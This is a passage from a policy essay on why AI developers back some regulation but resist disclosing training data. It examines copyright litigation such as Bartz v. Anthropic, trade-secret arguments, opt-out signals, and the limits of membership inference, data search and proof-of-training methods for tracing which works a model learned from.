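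The system could still favour incumbents in the long run. Large developers have lawyers and lobbyists who can find out what officials want. A newcomer that can't read the framework may not know whether it needs permission, and investors may hesitate to fund a model that the government could withdraw without warning. So far this is only a plausible risk, because none of the accounts of the dispute identifies a start-up that the framework kept out of the market.

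The episode suggests another reason developers might ask for legislation. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that some in the industry had begun to long for Biden-style regulation. Hendrix's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (2026) similarly argues for a more stable system. A company that has just lost its main products for three weeks may want clear rules even if it doesn't fear AI or want to exclude anyone. This could help explain why Anthropic's draft bill set such a high bar for blocking a model. That would serve Anthropic's interests by restraining the government, but it would do little to keep rivals out.

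### The reply that small developers are exempt

Defenders of the companies point out that many proposals exempt small developers. Amodei's does, which suggests that he isn't trying to burden start-ups.

Critics answer that legislators can lower a threshold later, once the regulator exists and the exempt firms have stopped following the issue. That could happen, but it is a prediction about future legislators, and the same argument could be made against almost any law with an exemption.

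A fixed threshold can come to cover smaller firms even if nobody changes it. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, observes that today's frontier model soon becomes ordinary, so a threshold based on it will eventually cover firms that may be unable to comply. He expected a given capability to become about ten times cheaper within roughly a year. At that rate, a model that costs $500 million to build now would cost $5 million in two years, and a firm earning $20 million could afford to build it but not to comply with the rule.

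Legislators could reduce this problem by raising the threshold as the frontier advances. Ball doubts this would be enough, because developers now update their models almost weekly and it is hard to say what counts as one model. He would regulate the leading companies rather than individual models. His own scheme would let developers opt in to oversight by private bodies in return for protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse. That might give large firms a new advantage if small ones could not afford the certification needed for this protection.

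A law that exempts small firms can still be meant to keep rivals out. Stigler found that small firms usually do better under regulation than their market share would suggest, because they have political influence. Under the oil import quotas, the smallest refiners could import 11.4% of their daily needs and the largest only 3.8%. Incumbents may accept generous terms for very small firms to get a law passed. They probably worry more about well-funded companies just behind the frontier, which would lose their exemption as they caught up.

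### What this view predicts

If developers back regulation to keep rivals out, they should support rules with high fixed costs, such as licences, mandatory audits and large compliance departments. They should oppose rules that cost incumbents most, including levies on revenue and liability that grows with the number of users. They should also want compliance to protect them in court. The audits and training blocks in Amodei's plan fit the prediction about fixed costs reasonably well, but his waiting period and his position on lawsuits count against this view.

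Whether this view predicts that large developers will support a data disclosure rule depends on what the rule requires. A large developer that has scraped the web for years may have billions of poorly documented items to account for, whereas a newcomer can keep good records from the start. Incumbents should therefore oppose a rule that makes them document their old data. But a rule that requires everyone to have an expensive documentation system would burden small firms more, and some opponents of AB 412, a California disclosure bill, say it would entrench large companies. If they are right, a developer that wanted protection from rivals should welcome the bill. If it opposes the bill anyway, it must have a reason for secrecy that outweighs the advantage over its rivals.

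## The view that developers avoid data disclosure because of lawsuits and competitors

A developer can have good reasons to hide its training data even if it neither fears AI nor wants the law to exclude its rivals. If it discloses what it copied, the copyright owners may sue, and competitors may learn how it built its model. Safety tests create neither problem, and on this view that difference is enough to explain why a company would accept testing but resist disclosure.

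### Who holds the evidence

An author who sues has to prove copying, but the developer holds the records, so she usually has to start with indirect evidence. The Copyright Alliance's *Transparency in Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, written on behalf of rights holders, describes how plaintiffs have done this. The New York Times showed ChatGPT producing long passages of its articles almost word for word, and Getty Images showed an image generator reproducing its watermark. This method works better for newspaper articles that appear all over the web than for a work such as *The Ferry at Low Water*, which a model may have been trained on without being able to reproduce it.

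A plaintiff who can afford court-ordered discovery may still not get records of the training data. An outside company may have assembled the dataset, or the developer may have deleted it. Matulionyte cites legal scholars who report that company lawyers tell developers to "mine everything and then destroy the training material".

A disclosure rule would make it much easier for a novelist to prove that a developer copied her work. The Copyright Alliance says that disclosure would be direct evidence of copying, and that developers oppose it for this reason. The group is campaigning for such a rule, so it has an interest in portraying developers this way, but OpenAI's experience supports its claim. When The New York Times sued OpenAI, its complaint relied on what the company had published about the data for GPT-2 and GPT-3, because OpenAI had published nothing comparable about GPT-4.

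Stability AI named the dataset behind the first versions of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, but disclosed less about the training data for each later version. Matulionyte thinks lawsuits may explain such changes. This explanation fits Stability AI better than OpenAI, which stopped describing its data before most of the suits began.

### Bartz v. Anthropic

The most expensive case so far began in 2024, when the novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic. The company had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate sites, according to the legal blog IP Update. It had also bought print books in bulk, cut off their bindings and scanned them. It kept both sets of copies in a permanent digital library, from which it drew training data for its Claude models.

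In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled on whether Anthropic's copying of books was fair use, the American defence that allows some copying without permission. Courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the defendant copied, and the effect on the market for the work. Alsup considered training separately from building Anthropic's library, according to the US Copyright Office's summary of the ruling, *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*.

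Alsup found that training was fair use, calling it "quintessentially transformative" and comparing the model to an aspiring writer who learns by reading. The authors had not alleged that Claude gave users copies of their books. Alsup also declined to count other possible harms from large numbers of competing machine-written books and the loss of fees for training licences.

Scanning the purchased books was also fair use, because Anthropic had only changed their format and had not shared the copies. Keeping the pirated books was not fair use, even if Anthropic later trained on them or bought copies.

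This made the source of a book more important legally than its use in training. Under Alsup's reasoning, Anthropic could have admitted training on *The Ferry at Low Water* with little risk if it had bought a copy, but it could owe damages for taking the book from a pirate library even if it never trained on it. A developer with pirated books therefore has a strong reason not to publish a record of where its data came from.

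In July 2025, Alsup allowed the authors to sue on behalf of a large class of copyright owners, and the two sides agreed to settle in August. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion for 482,460 works, or about $3,000 per work before lawyers' fees and costs. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín of the US District Court for the Northern District of California approved the settlement on 20 July 2026 in the *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). Several objectors have since appealed, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026).

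The settlement covered only about 7% as many works as Anthropic had downloaded. To qualify, a book needed a standard identifying number and had to be registered with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication. The registration also had to come before Anthropic downloaded the book or within three months of publication. The novelist could claim a payment, probably shared with her publisher, only if her book met these conditions and was on the list of works.

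Authors could check the list for a particular title. But the list recorded what Anthropic had downloaded, so an author who found her book there still didn't know whether it had been used to train Claude.

The settlement did not fully protect Anthropic either. The authors gave up their claims over past copying, but kept any claims about Claude's outputs or about Anthropic's conduct from 25 August 2025 onwards. The settlement also sets no precedent for other developers, as The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic's $1.5bn book piracy settlement* points out.

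### The damages arithmetic

American courts can award a fixed sum for each infringed work without proof of financial loss. The usual minimum is $750, which is also the most common award, and the maximum is $150,000. For 500,000 works:

500,000 × $750 = $375 million

500,000 × $150,000 = $75 billion

Anthropic paid about $3,000 per work, which is four times the usual minimum award of $750 and 2% of the $150,000 maximum. Even a small chance of the maximum could justify that amount. If Anthropic had been certain to lose, and the jury would award either $750 or $150,000 for every work, a 1.5% chance of the higher figure would have raised the expected award to about $3,000 per work. Anthropic was not certain to lose, but the highest award could have bankrupted it, which is a reason to pay more than the expected loss.

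### Other American cases at the end of 2026

Two days after Alsup's ruling, another judge in California, Vince Chhabria, ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a suit by authors over the training of its Llama models. He thought that training on copyrighted books would often not be fair use, but found that the authors had failed to show that machine-written text was diluting the market for their work. Meta still faces a claim about its use of torrents, a file-sharing method in which downloaders often upload parts of a file to others. As of July 2026, a trial on the remaining issues was scheduled (Contreras, 2026).

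The third major ruling went against Ross Intelligence, a defunct AI start-up that had built a legal search tool using editorial material from Thomson Reuters' Westlaw service. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled on 29 September 2026 that this was not fair use. Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, takes the decision to mean that training is not fair use wherever a licensing market for the data exists or is emerging. That is probably too broad. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, the court stressed that this was not a generative AI case, though lawyers expect plaintiffs to cite its reasoning against generative AI companies soon.

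The largest pending dispute combines suits against OpenAI and Microsoft by the Times, other publishers and a proposed class of authors. In September the parties asked Judge Sidney Stein in New York to decide fair use without a trial. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that by 11 November he had accepted 56 briefs from outsiders but had not ruled. The US government supports OpenAI's position on fair use.

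The publishers suing OpenAI say that 10.8 million works are at issue (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). If each work qualified for a separate award, the $750 minimum would add up to $8.1 billion. OpenAI may well win, but a company facing a claim of that size has a clear reason not to voluntarily disclose more of what it copied.

Some legal scholars, including Matthew Sag and Pamela Samuelson, have argued that if training is fair use, rights holders have no legitimate interest in knowing what a developer used. That argument is weaker after *Bartz*. An author whose book came from a pirate library may have a valid claim even though the training was lawful, and she can't find out that she has one unless the developer reveals its sources.

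### What a self-interested firm would choose

A firm that cares only about money would compare the cost of disclosure with the penalty for refusing it. The EU AI Act caps fines on providers of general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The cap would be $1.5 billion for a firm with $50 billion in revenue, the same amount as Anthropic's settlement, and $150 million for a firm with $5 billion in revenue.

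Suppose the larger firm took 500,000 registered books from pirate libraries and would pay $1.5 billion if their owners successfully sued. Suppose also that publishing a full list of sources would raise the chance of paying from 20% to 60%. If the firm publishes nothing, it has a 50% chance of the maximum fine. A vague summary reduces that to 5%, because the regulator may accept it. All these probabilities are invented. The table gives the firm's expected costs and those of a similar firm that licensed every book and so faces no infringement claims.

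| What the firm publishes | Expected cost with pirated books | Expected cost with licensed books |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $1.05 billion | $750 million |
| A vague summary | $375 million | $75 million |
| A full list | $900 million | $0 |

The firm with pirated books does best by publishing a vague summary. Openly refusing to publish would be its most expensive choice, so a large fine can get it to publish a summary, but not necessarily a useful one. The regulator could change this by rejecting vague summaries. If the chance of being fined for one rose above 40%, the firm would do better to publish the full list.

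The maximum fine for a firm with $5 billion in revenue is so small that, if the firm had trained on pirated books, it would rather publish nothing than a full list. If the books were licensed, a firm of either size would publish the full list unless the secrets in it were worth more than the expected fine for a vague summary, which is $75 million for the larger firm and $7.5 million for the smaller.

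### Trade secrets

Developers may have a competitive reason to withhold details of their training data. Most can crawl much the same web, so a developer's advantage may come from how it filters and mixes the data. OpenAI kept little more than 1% of the web text it downloaded for GPT-3. Finding a good mixture can require training many trial models, most of which turn out worse. A competitor that saw the final mixture could skip those failed experiments.

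Even a partial list of sources could help a rival. A rival considering ten sources could combine them in 1,024 ways, including using none. If it identifies four that a successful developer used, only 64 combinations remain. It might also learn which publishers are willing to sell licences, while publishers might learn how much the developer depends on them and charge it more.

Matulionyte quotes another scholar, who calls training data the "secret recipe" of AI and fears that forced disclosure would give developers less reason to innovate. The French developer Mistral treats its data and training methods as trade secrets, and xAI makes a similar argument in its constitutional challenge to California's disclosure law.

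Matulionyte accepts that a carefully selected private dataset can be valuable, but doubts that a developer gains much by hiding its use of public datasets that rivals already have. She is mostly right. The proportions in which a developer combines public datasets could still be a real secret, but the developer could withhold those and still name the datasets.

She also points out that American law protects a trade secret only if the information has economic value because others don't know it. Wanting to avoid embarrassment or lawsuits is not enough. If a developer hides the name of a pirate library because it fears being sued, the name is probably not a trade secret.

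Confidential disclosure to a regulator would resolve most of the remaining concern. Courts already do something similar. In *Bartz*, the plaintiffs' lawyers obtained extensive evidence from Anthropic under a protective order, and some filings stayed sealed until January 2026. Information could leak, or an official could later work for a rival, but a developer faces the same risk whenever one of its engineers leaves.

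Confidential inspection by a regulator would keep a developer's training data secret from rivals but might not protect the developer from lawsuits. The regulator might tell copyright owners if it found pirated copies of their books, or a court might order it to hand over its findings. A developer worried only about competitors should accept confidential inspection and be willing to tell a novelist whether it used her book. A rival would learn almost nothing from that answer, particularly if people could ask only about works they owned. A developer worried about lawsuits would find the novelist's question much more threatening than a competitor's.

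### Technical reasons for disclosing less

Developers can also argue that their technology makes disclosure unnecessary or impossible. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) argues that companies use techniques presented as protecting privacy, fairness or safety to reduce oversight. It builds on the legal scholar Tim Wu's work on file-sharing networks, whose designers tried to write software that fell outside copyright law. According to the paper, AI companies use technology both to avoid existing laws and to influence new ones.

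Their best example for training data is Google's response to a draft of the EU AI Act in 2021. Google wanted the law to prioritize privacy techniques such as federated learning, which trains a model on data that stays on users' devices. It said these techniques would make it hard to prove compliance with the draft's dataset requirements or to give regulators direct access to the data.

This argument is partly true, since a company can't hand over data it never held, but it doesn't apply to a developer that has copied web pages and books onto its own servers. Yew and Judge also note that the final Act contains no explicit exemption for these techniques. The episode is therefore good evidence that a company used privacy technology to argue for less access, but not that the argument succeeded.

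Their discussion of synthetic data, meaning data generated by other AI models, identifies a more practical problem. Suppose a model trained on *The Ferry at Low Water* writes a thousand sea stories, and a developer trains a second model on them. The developer could truthfully disclose the stories as synthetic, and the novelist would find no trace of her book. Critics call this "copyright laundering". Adobe promoted its Firefly image generator as safe from copyright claims, although some of its training images came from Midjourney, another image generator, which was trained on human work. Synthetic data has many legitimate uses, so its presence isn't evidence of evasion. But a useful disclosure rule would need to require developers to disclose which model generated the data and what that model was trained on.

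The examples about safety testing are less convincing. Amodei wrote in a 2024 letter that the immaturity of AI testing was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early", and OpenAI had made a similar point in 2023. Yew and Judge see such statements as a way to keep rules voluntary. That interpretation fits the letter reasonably well, but Amodei now advocates compulsory testing. Google asked the EU to exempt open-source software, and the final Act includes such an exemption. However, developers of open general-purpose models must still publish a summary of their training data.

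Yew and Judge do not claim that these techniques fail to protect anyone. Encryption can protect users' messages and also save a company from having to search them for the police. Their evidence shows that a technical safeguard can reduce a company's legal obligations, but not that the company adopted it for that purpose.

### What developers would disclose

If developers fear lawsuits, they would probably publish summaries too general for anyone to identify a particular work. They would probably say more about data they licensed, bought or commissioned, and about openly published datasets whose terms clearly allow training, and say least about books and scraped web pages. If Stein rules for OpenAI, developers would probably become more willing to admit that they trained on copyrighted books, but no more willing to say where they got them.

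A developer that fears competitors would also hide its licensed sources and the proportions of its data mixture, but would accept confidential inspection. So far, the evidence on licensed data favours this explanation. Of the thirteen companies in the 2025 transparency index, only IBM named its licensed sources, although publishers can't sue over copying they agreed to. Some contracts may forbid developers to name the publisher. Lawsuits could also matter here, because if other courts adopt the broad reading of the Ross decision, plaintiffs could use every licence a developer reveals as evidence that a licensing market exists and that the developer should have paid them too.

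## The view that tracing training data is impractical or of little use

A developer with nothing to hide might still oppose a data disclosure rule because it thinks the rule would waste everyone's time. It could have two independent reasons for thinking so. One is that nobody can trace training data at the scale of a modern model. The other is that a full account of the data would do little good even if someone could produce it.

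The claim that tracing is impractical has some force, because a large model learns from trillions of words and the same text often appears in many places. *The Ferry at Low Water*, for example, is on the author's website and in the pirate library, and reviewers may have quoted paragraphs of it. Few such copies come with a reliable statement of who owns the text. Opponents of California's AB 412 therefore say the bill requires information that does not exist.

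"Tracing" can mean keeping records, obeying an owner's instructions, testing a model from outside, searching the data or proving what went into a training run. These tasks vary widely in difficulty and in how much help they require from the developer.

### Keeping records and auditing licences

The simplest way to trace training data is to keep records while collecting it. A crawler already has the address and fetch time of each page. The developer can store both with a fingerprint of the text, and add a note whenever a filter changes or removes the page. If the developer buys data, it can attach the contract. At 500 bytes per record, records for 10 billion documents would take up 5 terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive.

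Establishing the rights is much harder than storing the records, since a web address doesn't show who wrote the text or on what terms others may use it. Auditors can work some of this out by tracing a dataset back to its sources and reading the licence at each step. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of machine learning and legal researchers, did this in 2023 for more than 1,800 public text datasets. It found that popular hosting sites omitted the licence for over 70% of them and often gave the wrong one for the rest. Such audits are feasible, but they take skilled labour, and information that a dataset's first publisher didn't record may be permanently lost.

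Outsiders can audit only the datasets they can see. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that nobody can find out whether people consented to the use of their data by questioning a model. Even a regulator would struggle to confirm that a developer had licensed all its training data, and might have to wait for owners to complain.

The claim that tracing training data is impractical is strong against a rule that requires developers to identify the owner of every old web page, but weak against one that requires them to name their datasets, the main sites they crawled and the licences they paid for. IBM earned perfect scores for disclosing its data, and some small developers with far fewer staff than OpenAI or Google have published good summaries under the EU's rules.

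### Opt-out signals and Media Manager

Owners who can refuse in advance have less need to trace their work afterwards. The oldest way to refuse is robots.txt, a file that lists which of a website's pages crawlers may visit. Websites have used it for decades, and crawlers obey it voluntarily. In 2023 OpenAI began to let sites use it to express preferences about AI training. The company wrote in *Our approach to data and AI* (2024) that it considers these signals "each time we train a new model". If that is accurate, OpenAI can match much of its stored web text to the sites it came from, which is most of the work of compiling a list of domains.

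OpenAI admitted in the same post that such signals are incomplete, because many creators don't control the websites where their work appears. The novelist can block crawlers from her own site, but the pirate library has no reason to block them from its copies of her books. OpenAI therefore promised a tool called Media Manager, which would let creators tell the company what they owned and whether it could be used for training. The tool would have to recognise copyrighted text, images, audio and video from many sources. OpenAI said this would take "cutting-edge machine learning research" and aimed to finish the tool by 2025.

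OpenAI missed its deadline for the opt-out tool, as PetaPixel's *OpenAI Fails to Deliver Opt-Out System for Photographers* (2025) and BGR's *It's 2025 And OpenAI's AI Tool To Protect Creators Is Still Missing* (2025) reported that January, and the tool does not appear to have launched since. The problem may have been too hard, or OpenAI may have given its engineers other priorities. Recognising a cropped photograph or a re-edited video is difficult, so the failure is some evidence that tracing training data is impractical. It is weak evidence about text, which is much easier to search.

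Attempts to agree on a common standard have also gone slowly. The IETF, the main standards body for the internet, set up a working group on AI preferences nearly two years ago. The group failed to reach consensus on its drafts, and its chairs then proposed cutting the contentious terms to finish a basic version. *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2025) listed August 2026 as the target for submitting the text for publication. That month's version, *AI Preference Vocabulary* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), still carried a warning that its contents did not reflect consensus. The group is also not designing any means of enforcement.

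On 30 October 2026, Kevin Kelley of Anthropic submitted his own short proposal to the group, *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI each said the same day that they would follow it (Sasson, 2026, *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*). A website's owner adds a block to its robots.txt file under a reserved name and lists the pages to keep out of training. In Kelley's example, a site refuses training on everything except its press kit. A rule addressed to all crawlers doesn't count as an opt-out, so owners who already have one must edit their files again.

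None of those three companies had started to honour the signal when Sasson wrote. OpenAI promised to do so "in the coming months" in *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*, and the companies' timelines differ (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary*). The signal's meaning will differ between companies. At Google it will also cover grounding, in which Gemini draws on web pages to support an answer (Rijo, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*). Microsoft will stop treating two older tags as opt-outs on 1 March 2027, so sites that rely on them will no longer be opted out at Microsoft unless they switch to the signal.

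Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, criticizes the announcements for leaving out important context about the standards process and policy debates over search and competition. Her caution seems right, since the four companies backed one employee's draft while a broader group was still arguing. But the episode also shows that competitors can agree on a technical measure for training data within days when it suits them.

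An opt-out covers only future training, so a novelist can't use it to find out whether a developer has already used her book. She also can't easily check that a developer honors it, because her server's logs record which crawlers visited but not what their owners did with the text.

### Testing a model from the outside

Membership inference is an attempt to determine from a model's behaviour whether a particular text was in its training data. A language model assigns a probability to each token in a text, given the tokens before it. Training on a text usually raises these probabilities slightly. The tester feeds in the text, averages the logarithms of the probabilities, and flags the text as likely training data if the average is above a chosen threshold.

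But some texts are predictable even to a model that hasn't seen them. A standard legal notice is easier to predict than an experimental novel, whether or not the model has seen either. A better test compares the model's score with that of a reference model that is as similar as possible but did not train on the text.

Early results overstated how well tests could detect whether a model had trained on a text. Researchers often used old Wikipedia pages as the texts a model had seen and recent pages as the ones it hadn't, so a test could succeed just by telling old pages from new ones. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) recount in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* that, on several of these benchmarks, a classifier that never used the model did better than published methods.

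Results from fairer comparisons are modest. The usual measure is the AUC, the chance that a test scores a random text from the training data above a random text from outside it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025) applied one of the strongest known tests to models of up to a billion parameters. The test did better than guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings.

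In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tried 18 tests for whether a text was in a model's training data. They used OLMo 2, a family of models whose training data anyone can download, and matched the texts inside and outside that data for vocabulary and, where possible, for date and quality. One of the simplest tests had the best average AUC, 0.68, where 0.5 is chance. When they deliberately mismatched the texts, AUCs moved by as much as 0.42, so a poor choice of comparison texts can badly distort the results.

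Bigger models may not make it easier to tell whether a text was in the training data. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the standard explanation that large models are trained on more data with fewer repetitions, and so overfit less to any single text. Shi and colleagues found that tests improved as OLMo 2 grew from 1 billion to 13 billion parameters, but levelled off at 32 billion.

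Banaei and colleagues ran the cleanest experiment so far. They repeated the official final stretch of pretraining for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2, which covers 50 billion tokens, and slipped in new documents. They had first sorted candidates into 7,814 pairs that were alike in source, length and difficulty, and tossed a coin to decide which of each pair to insert. The Allen Institute for AI, which makes OLMo, had published its own run with the same data in the same order, so the two models differed only because of the insertions and small hardware effects. For each pair, they calculated:

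effect = (gain in predictability of the inserted document) − (gain of its partner)

For documents the model was trained on once, the average effect was 0.0221 on the logarithmic scale, so the model gave each token about 2% more probability. In 85% of pairs, the inserted document gained more than its partner. Training on a document once clearly leaves a trace, but the effect varied so much between documents that its standard deviation, 0.0309, was larger than the average. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of documents outside the training data, the main test identified only 3.8% of those the model was trained on, and a refined version identified 8.8%. Both tests used the Allen Institute's near-identical model as the reference, which no real investigator would have.

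Documents outside the training data also became more predictable when the training data included similar ones. For scientific papers, this gain averaged 0.0421, almost twice the effect of adding a paper itself to the training data. A model trained on hundreds of sea novels might predict *The Ferry at Low Water* easily without having been trained on it.

Even a somewhat better test would be a poor way to search for infringement, because the developer would not have used most of the works checked. Suppose a test detects 10% of the works a developer used and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. If an agency applies it to one million works, of which the developer used 1%, the test will correctly flag about 1,000 works and wrongly flag about 9,900.

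| | Used in training | Not used in training |
|---|---|---|
| Works | 10,000 | 990,000 |
| Flagged | 1,000 | 9,900 |
| Not flagged | 9,000 | 980,100 |

About 91% of the flags are false, so no court should accept one without other evidence. The test also misses nine-tenths of the works the developer used.

The same test is more useful when the novelist already has a reason for suspicion. If she knows that her book was in a pirate library and that a developer took roughly half of that library, the chance that it took her book is about 50% before she runs the test. A flag would raise this to 91%. If the test didn't flag her book, the chance would fall only to 48%, so the developer could not use the test to clear itself.

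Testing works much better for collections. Banaei and colleagues calculate that 13 pairs of matched documents give an 80% chance of detecting that a model trained on the collection. A publisher might try this with 13 novels and 13 similar manuscripts that it never released, though nobody has shown that the figure holds for novels. The figure also depends on having a very close reference model. With an earlier public version of the same model, the tester needs 87 pairs. Detection improves when documents are repeated in the training data. The test caught 41% of papers that the model had seen four times and 79% of those it had seen eight times, although each figure rests on only about a hundred pairs.

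Outsiders can run such tests without permission, but only on models that reveal their token probabilities, and they can build a close reference only if they know the training recipe. The method is therefore weakest against secretive developers. Authors could improve their chances by planting unique phrases or statistical marks in their work before publishing it. Shen and colleagues consider this a promising line of research, provided the marks survive a developer's attempts to remove them. It would not help with work already published without such marks, such as a novel from 2012.

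### Searching the training data

Anyone who has the training data can search it directly, without statistics. The usual tool is an index of every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the words that follow. A computer finds a phrase by repeatedly halving the part of the index left to search, as a reader might look up a word in a dictionary. For 4 trillion tokens, about the amount in the main training stage of the smallest OLMo 2 model, this takes around 42 halvings.

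The Allen Institute built a public tool called OLMoTrace on this principle in 2025. When an OLMo model answers a user's question, the tool looks for passages of the answer that appear word for word in the training data. It favours long and unusual passages, because phrases such as "on the other hand" are common. Within seconds, it shows the documents that contain them.

University researchers now routinely run such searches when preparing studies. Shi and colleagues indexed the full training data of each OLMo 2 model to be sure which texts it had not been trained on. They split each candidate text into overlapping runs of 13 tokens and rejected the text if 20% or more of the runs appeared in the index. Banaei and colleagues searched 8.3 tebibytes of data for matches of at least 40 words and discarded 156 documents they had expected to be new.

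A match between a model's answer and a training document doesn't prove that the document caused the answer, because the model may have learned the same words elsewhere. A search for exact phrases can also miss a paraphrase or a translation. Shen and colleagues describe recent work in which models reproduced passages even though the training data contained none of the passages' word sequences. A developer could exploit this by altering texts just enough that a search wouldn't find them. A model could also reproduce an author's passage when the developer hadn't copied it, and she would then wrongly conclude from the output that the developer had.

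These problems matter less for the novelist's question. Her book is long and distinctive, so a search for a few dozen sentences would almost certainly find an intact copy. If the model is closed, only its developer can run that search, but it could do so without revealing anything else. OpenAI must have run a similar search to find the BIG-bench questions in GPT-4's training data, so a developer could search for sentences from a novel in the same way.

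### Proving what went into a training run

A regulator could check a developer's account of its data by repeating the whole training run, but this is impractical. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, observe that a government would need as much computing power as all the developers it audited combined. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) adds that developers probably won't hand over their data and weights.

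Choi and colleagues proposed a cheaper procedure, which they call proof of training data. Before training, the developer computes a hash of every document, a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters a single character. It combines the hashes into one number:

seed = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₐ), r)

H is the hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the documents, and r is a random number the developer picks. The seed fixes both the model's starting weights and the order in which it reads the documents. If the developer later swaps one document for another in its account, the seed changes and gives an order that doesn't match the model's training history.

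During training, the developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, as most large developers do anyway. Afterwards it gives the verifier the data, the code and the checkpoints. The verifier looks for sudden jumps between checkpoints, and for signs that each one has briefly memorised the documents it was just trained on. It then repeats the training between some pairs of consecutive checkpoints and measures how much each result differs from the saved copy. Hardware doesn't behave identically every time, so the verifier allows a small difference.

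The new checks added about 1.3% to the cost of training when the verifier sampled 1% of the documents. That would be $6.5 million on a $500 million run, not counting the cost of any retraining. In trials on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, the procedure exposed fabricated checkpoints and histories stitched together from two different runs. Retraining also caught a developer that secretly added 5% of unrelated data to a single segment.

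*SciCheck* (2026), a recent system for checking published machine learning research, makes cheating harder. The researcher who trains the model posts a fingerprint of the checkpoints to a public ledger at the end of each pass through the data. Only then does a random draw decide which segments the verifier will repeat, so the researcher can't prepare those segments specially. If a fraction f of the segments is false and the verifier repeats k of them, the chance of catching at least one is about:

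1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

With 5% of segments false, 60 checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one. But the method would not help the novelist, because a developer could hide one book in a single segment. By the same formula, 60 random checks of 10,000 segments would have a 0.6% chance of finding it. Choi and colleagues accept that, for this reason, their procedure cannot yet detect copyright violations. It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, because the data for it does not exist until the model produces it.

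Proof of training data could still support a regulator's confidential audit. A developer that concealed a large source, such as a pirate library of several million books, would risk being caught, although the proof could not rule out the use of a single stolen novel.

### What each method needs from the developer

| Method | What it can establish | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Records and licence audits | Sources and terms, where someone wrote them down | Keep records and share them, unless the datasets are public |
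| Opt-out signals | An owner's wishes about future training | Obey them |
| Membership inference | Probable use of a collection, rarely of one work | Reveal token probabilities, and ideally the training recipe |
| Searching the data | Whether a distinctive text is there | Publish the data or run the search |
| Proof of training data | That no large source is missing from the account | Fix the data order in advance, and give a verifier the data, code and checkpoints |

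Membership inference is the only tracing method that outsiders can use without the developer's cooperation, and it is the least reliable one for a single work. Tracing is therefore impractical at present for everyone outside the company, but much less so for the developer. If a company cites the failures of membership inference as evidence that tracing cannot work, it is citing a difficulty caused by its own secrecy.

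### Whether disclosure would do any good

The claim that disclosure would not help has better support from independent scholars. Shen and colleagues identify three ways disclosure laws fall short of what they are meant to achieve.

A law may require developers to disclose the wrong information. A statement that the data includes copyrighted material, for example, would be true of nearly every large model and help almost nobody. An author needs to know whether the data includes her own work, and no current policy requires developers to tell her. Even the complete dataset might not show whether a model is biased, because a developer can give some examples extra weight during training, so the model can be biased or fair whether or not the dataset is balanced.

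Supporters often compare data disclosure to nutrition labels on food, but Shen and colleagues argue that those labels show how hard disclosure rules are to enforce. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration sampled products and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. It later gave up random sampling, and from 1998 to 2008 it won only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Checking disclosures about a model would be harder, because agencies have no equivalent of laboratory food testing and most have few people who could do the analysis.

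Even accurate information about training data may have no effect. American home buyers can receive 50 different disclosure forms, yet predatory lending still happens. Customers can't punish a developer for its data practices if every good model relies on the same ones. Companies may also comply in unhelpful ways. After the United States required labels to declare sesame, more products listed it, because a firm is less likely to be penalized for declaring too much than too little. A developer could similarly name thousands of sources without indicating which mattered.

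Orr argues that lists of data don't show why a developer chose that data, because developers build datasets by trial and error and then write documentation that makes their choices look inevitable. For example, nobody outside the companies knows how they choose which pages their crawlers visit first. Orr uses the legal scholar Evelyn Douek's phrase "transparency theater" for disclosures that satisfy a law without making anyone accountable.

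The usual reply is that disclosure is only a first step. Shen and colleagues largely agree, calling it necessary but not sufficient for protecting copyright. Journalists, researchers and lawyers can read documents that ordinary customers never will. In *Bartz*, for example, a record of which books Anthropic had downloaded allowed authors to claim $1.5 billion without any consumer having to change chatbots. The record came from a lawsuit rather than a disclosure law, but it only listed contents and did not explain anyone's reasons.

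A weak first disclosure law can use up the political will for a second one, and legislators may believe they have dealt with the problem. Shen and colleagues worry that enforcing disclosure could draw staff away from policing worse practices, and that the burden could fall on small companies while large ones carry on as before. They therefore recommend that each law have one clear goal, require a standard format and give a named agency enough money to check the results.

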